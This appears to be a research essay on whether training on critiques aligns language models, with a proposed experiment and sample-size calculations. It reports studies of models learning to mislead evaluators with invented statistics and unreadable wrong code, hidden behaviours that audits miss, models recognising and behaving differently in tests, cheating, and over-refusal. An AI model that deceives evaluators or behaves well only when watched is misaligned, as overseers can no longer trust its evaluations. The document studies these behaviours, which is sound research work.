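Even without a reward model, a model can learn to satisfy a critic without improving its answers. Suppose a critic objects to a medical claim because it has no source. The reviser could remove the claim, find a real source or invent one, and a critic that doesn't check sources would accept all three. Training on revisions with invented sources would make such sources more common, and later critiques would not correct them. Revision is a weaker search than reinforcement learning, though, because a reviser usually makes one or a few attempts to do what the comment asks, while reinforcement learning can try thousands of answers and reinforce whichever scores best.

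Choosing when to stop training is also a form of selection. If developers compare several versions of a model and keep the one that a judge scores highest, they favour versions that the judge overrates. Ye and Benton avoided some of this bias by checking the policy against the expert during training.

### Which parts of the argument survive

The point about ambiguity is the strongest, because an accurate critique can rule out a wrong explanation that a score leaves open, especially if the critique stays in the prompt during training. The point about process is weaker for ILF than for SDPO, which can use a comment to correct particular words. However, SDPO lacks ILF's fixed set of revisions, which people can read before the model is trained on them.

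Imitation still has an advantage over reinforcement learning against a flawed reward model. Fine-tuning once on a fixed set of revisions gives the model no running score to optimize, and the loss doesn't reward answers outside that set. This advantage shrinks when a judge picks the revisions or the loop repeats many times, and it doesn't protect against faults that the critic misses or the reviser passes on.

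## What evidence would show that the method aligns a model

A critique can improve an answer without improving the model that wrote it. The statement that repeated critiques align a model therefore contains four claims, and each needs a separate comparison to test it.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The revision is better | The revision against the first answer, and against a revision written without a critique |
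| The trained model is better with no critique in its prompt | Its first answers against those of a model trained on revisions written without critiques |
| Further rounds keep helping | Several rounds against one round with the same number of critiques |
| The model behaves well where nobody gave feedback | Its behaviour on requests and in settings that no critique covered |

Self-Refine supports only the first claim, because it leaves the model unchanged. ILF's summaries support the first claim and part of the second, but its test of further rounds was too small to settle the third. The fourth claim has the least evidence, since most experiments tested models on the kind of task they were trained on.

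### One experiment for all four claims

An experiment could test all four if every method started from the same model and used the same amount of expert time. The task could be answering requests for advice, which needs both accuracy and tact. For a quarter of the requests, specialists would work out the right answers beforehand with no time limit, and neither the critics nor the evaluators would see those answers.

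Writing 2,000 critiques takes about 100 hours at the ILF annotators' pace of three minutes each, so three rounds would take about 300 hours. The real figures would be higher because advice takes longer to assess than a short summary.

| Arm | Expert time | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and fine-tune | 2,000 critiques in each of three rounds | The starting model revises each answer, and training uses the revisions from all rounds so far |
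| Self-distillation | The same | The model with the critique in its prompt teaches the model without it |
| Written principles | 300 hours spent writing principles, reading the results and amending the text | The model critiques and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions |
| Reward model | 2,000 critiques in each of three rounds | A grader learns from the critiques, and reinforcement learning uses its scores |
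| One large round | 6,000 critiques of the starting model's answers | Revise and fine-tune, once |
| No critique | None | The model simply tries again, then trains on the second attempts |
| Shuffled critiques | None, because it reuses the first round's critiques | Each answer comes with a critique of a different answer, for one round |

All the arms start with the same model, so they can share the first 2,000 critiques. After that, the arms' models give different answers, so each arm needs its own critiques. The total is about 1,200 hours for each starting model. For comparison, Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their dataset and human evaluations.

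If shuffled critiques, which were written about other answers, beat no critique, the experts' general standards helped. If real critiques beat shuffled ones, the comments on particular answers helped too. The researchers should shuffle critiques only among requests on the same topic, because a model can ignore a comment about mortgages when the question is about a rash. Self-distillation needs its own shuffled and no-critique controls, since a teacher may benefit more from general advice than a reviser does.

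The revision arms should train on a randomly chosen revision, because selecting one with a prompted judge would account for some of the improvement. In the reward-model arm, expert time spent checking for over-optimisation should count toward the 300 hours, because Ye and Benton found that such checks can take a lot of expert time.

Researchers should run the whole experiment twice, starting once from a model with preference training and once from a model without it. Olmo 3 is suitable because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, including one after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. The 32-billion-parameter version is a better choice than the smaller one because small models have often failed to use critiques. The researchers would also have to check that no preference-trained model wrote the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning,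 because otherwise even the earlier checkpoint would not be free of a reward model's influence.

### How many comparisons it needs

When two methods are about equally good, the standard error of a win rate is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons. ILF's test set had 698 posts, which gives 1.9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.3 points. Turning the formula round gives the number of comparisons for a difference d:

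n = 2.8² × 0.25 / d²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

A test with 698 comparisons would detect a true win rate of 53% only about a third of the time. This matters most for the claim about further rounds, because later rounds usually improve the model less than the first.

These figures are for head-to-head comparisons. If each method is instead compared with a common reference, as in ILF's main evaluation, the difference between two methods' win rates includes the sampling error of both. With 698 separate comparisons per method, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and only gaps of about 7.5 points or more are reliably detectable. Testing many pairs of methods also raises the chance of a false positive. With six planned pairs and a correspondingly stricter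 significance threshold, detecting a 53% win rate takes about 3,400 head-to-head comparisons per pair.

Repeated judgements of the same request add less information than judgements of new requests. Suppose researchers collect 2,200 comparisons by asking four people about each of 550 requests, and the judgements on one request have a correlation of 0.3. The result is only as precise as about 1,160 independent comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) accounts for this by treating each question and all its paraphrases as a single unit. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 40% too small, the study needs almost three times as many comparisons to reach the precision it reported.

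Having people compare more answers doesn't reduce the effect of luck in training. If the scores from repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 2.8 points with one run each and 1.3 points with five runs each. Extra runs can reuse the first round's critiques, but in later rounds each run needs its own, so repeating only the first round would avoid collecting new critiques.

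### Approval without correctness

Even a precise win rate measures only what evaluators prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with known answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Each test used 250 questions.

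| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With 250 questions, the difference between two approval rates can have a standard error of 4.5 points, so the two smaller gains in approval are uncertain. The increases in accepted errors are much larger, and in every setting most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF.

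In one answer, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had never used those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result. When the researchers used correctness as the reward, the model misled people far less often.

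A critic with three minutes can be misled as easily as an evaluator with the same time. Someone who believes the invented statistics will comment on something else, and the statistics will remain in the revision. But critique methods may still do less damage, because revision is a weaker search than reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues leave open whether feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong would make evaluators harder to mislead. The requests with known answers would help settle this. For every arm, the researchers should report approval, correctness and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept.

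### Measures that training did not target

The evaluators should be people who wrote no critiques and do not know which method produced each answer. They should have more time than the critics and be free to look things up. At ten minutes each, 2,200 comparisons take about 370 hours, which is more than the hours budgeted for feedback in any arm.

A language model could judge additional answers, but its errors would matter more here than in some other studies. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. Training on critiques makes this exception more likely if the critic and the judge overlook the same faults.

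To test behaviour where nobody gave feedback, the researchers should leave whole topics out of training and vary the form of the request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with that model in early 2026, gives two examples of why the form matters. The model reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. In a small pilot test in a spreadsheet program, it also helped with some harmful tasks that it rarely or never helped with in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training probably works less well in that setting.

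Long conversations need separate tests because a model that answers the first message well can answer worse after a user keeps pressing it. The tests should include some real users, since simulated users have failed to reproduce how users' and models' flattery reinforce each other.

Flattery is easy to measure with pairs of requests. The model assesses a flawed business plan that the user attributes to a stranger, then the same plan when the user claims it as their own, and the difference between the assessments shows how much the model flatters. Researchers can measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. They should report refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the harmful requests alone.

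An overall score can hide such changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight, while the average over seven dimensions did not change. Averages also don't separate how often a model misbehaves from how serious the misbehavior is. Anthropic points out that a model could get a middling score for cooperating with misuse either by giving detailed advice on chemical weapons 25% of the time when asked or by always explaining how to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

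Kaplan's study also provides a way to check the measures. They should show no difference between two samples from the same model, and a clear difference when a model has been trained on deliberately harmful data. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An experiment on critiques should therefore test reasoning models with reasoning on and off, and include a copy trained on critiques that ask for bad advice.

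If 1,000 adversarial requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, a service receiving a million such requests a day would produce 3,000 failures daily.

### Audits for concealed behaviour

Tests for known faults can miss faults nobody thought of. An alignment audit looks for such faults by investigating whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden aims. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the idea of such audits to researchers who trained a model with a hidden objective and then compared methods for finding it.

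Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well such audits work. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily disclose, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and make up to ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

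A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produced a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 6.7% if the audit detects such a behaviour 35.5% of the time, and to 4.5% if it detects one 58.0% of the time.

Repeating the audit helps less than one would expect from these figures, because some behaviours are consistently harder to find. The investigator detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. With a tool that supplied long test conversations, it detected deference in 41 runs and concern for animal welfare in 37. Deference is one of the most likely side effects of training on users' comments, so an audit of such a model should include long conversations.

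Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. ILF and Constitutional AI also train on examples, so faults they introduce may be harder to audit too. Planted faults may also differ from accidental ones. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activations and had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained models.

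### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in an evaluation because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results were not much evidence either way.

Counting such mentions is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model on simulated research tasks, and Anthropic published the results.

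| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test in a pair of conversations | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. Reading a model's internal activations does not yet reliably show when it has recognised a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods, and none could reliably predict from the activations when the sign would appear.

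Starting with a lightly trained model does not avoid the problem of models recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that Olmo 3's activations already distinguished test questions from ordinary requests after pretraining alone, and did so better after supervised fine-tuning. Using one of the Chinese models common in critique experiments would not avoid the problem either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

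How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour matters for the proposed experiment, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. But telling it the test's correct objective changed the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

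Other results suggest that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests made it misbehave more in some scenarios. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a line saying that the task measured behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should report how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model recognises one.

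The researchers could check whether recognising tests affects the results by running a sample of every arm's tests twice, once with a line saying that the test measures behaviour and once without it. If the models in one arm improve much more than the others when the line is present, their lead in ordinary tests may come from recognising that they are being tested.

Researchers can also make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best model they tested could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tasks that offered a chance to sabotage research still looked more like tests, so a realistic setting cannot fully disguise an unusual request.

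Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue each one toward a situation they wanted to test. In pairwise comparisons with other real sessions, a judge chose the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios invented from scratch 29%. In 900 such audits, no model said it was being tested, though some may have recognised this without saying so. The same design could test whether a model flatters users who ask for advice, by continuing a real conversation until the user asks for approval of a bad decision and then checking the model's next answer.

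### Results that would count against the method

The researchers should decide before training what would count as failure. If critiques shuffled among answers work as well as real ones, comments on particular answers add nothing, and experts could write general advice once. An even split over 2,200 independent comparisons would establish this, because the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 52% and exclude all but a small advantage for real critiques. A non-significant difference alone would not be enough.

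The case for repetition would fail if three rounds did no better than one large round with the same number of critiques. It would also fail if approval rose from round to round while evaluators accepted more wrong answers, since the model would then be learning which errors its critics overlook.

If the method worked only from the preference-trained starting model, critiques could still be useful for steering it, but they would depend on preferences it had already learned. If the model improved on the training topics but flattered more, refused more harmless requests, or behaved well only when told that someone was measuring it, the first three claims could hold while the fourth did not.

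If the reward-model arm led on correctness and on unfamiliar requests, training a reward model on the experts' judgements would be the better use of their time. If it led only on approval and evaluators accepted more of its errors, the result would favour the methods that train on critiques directly.
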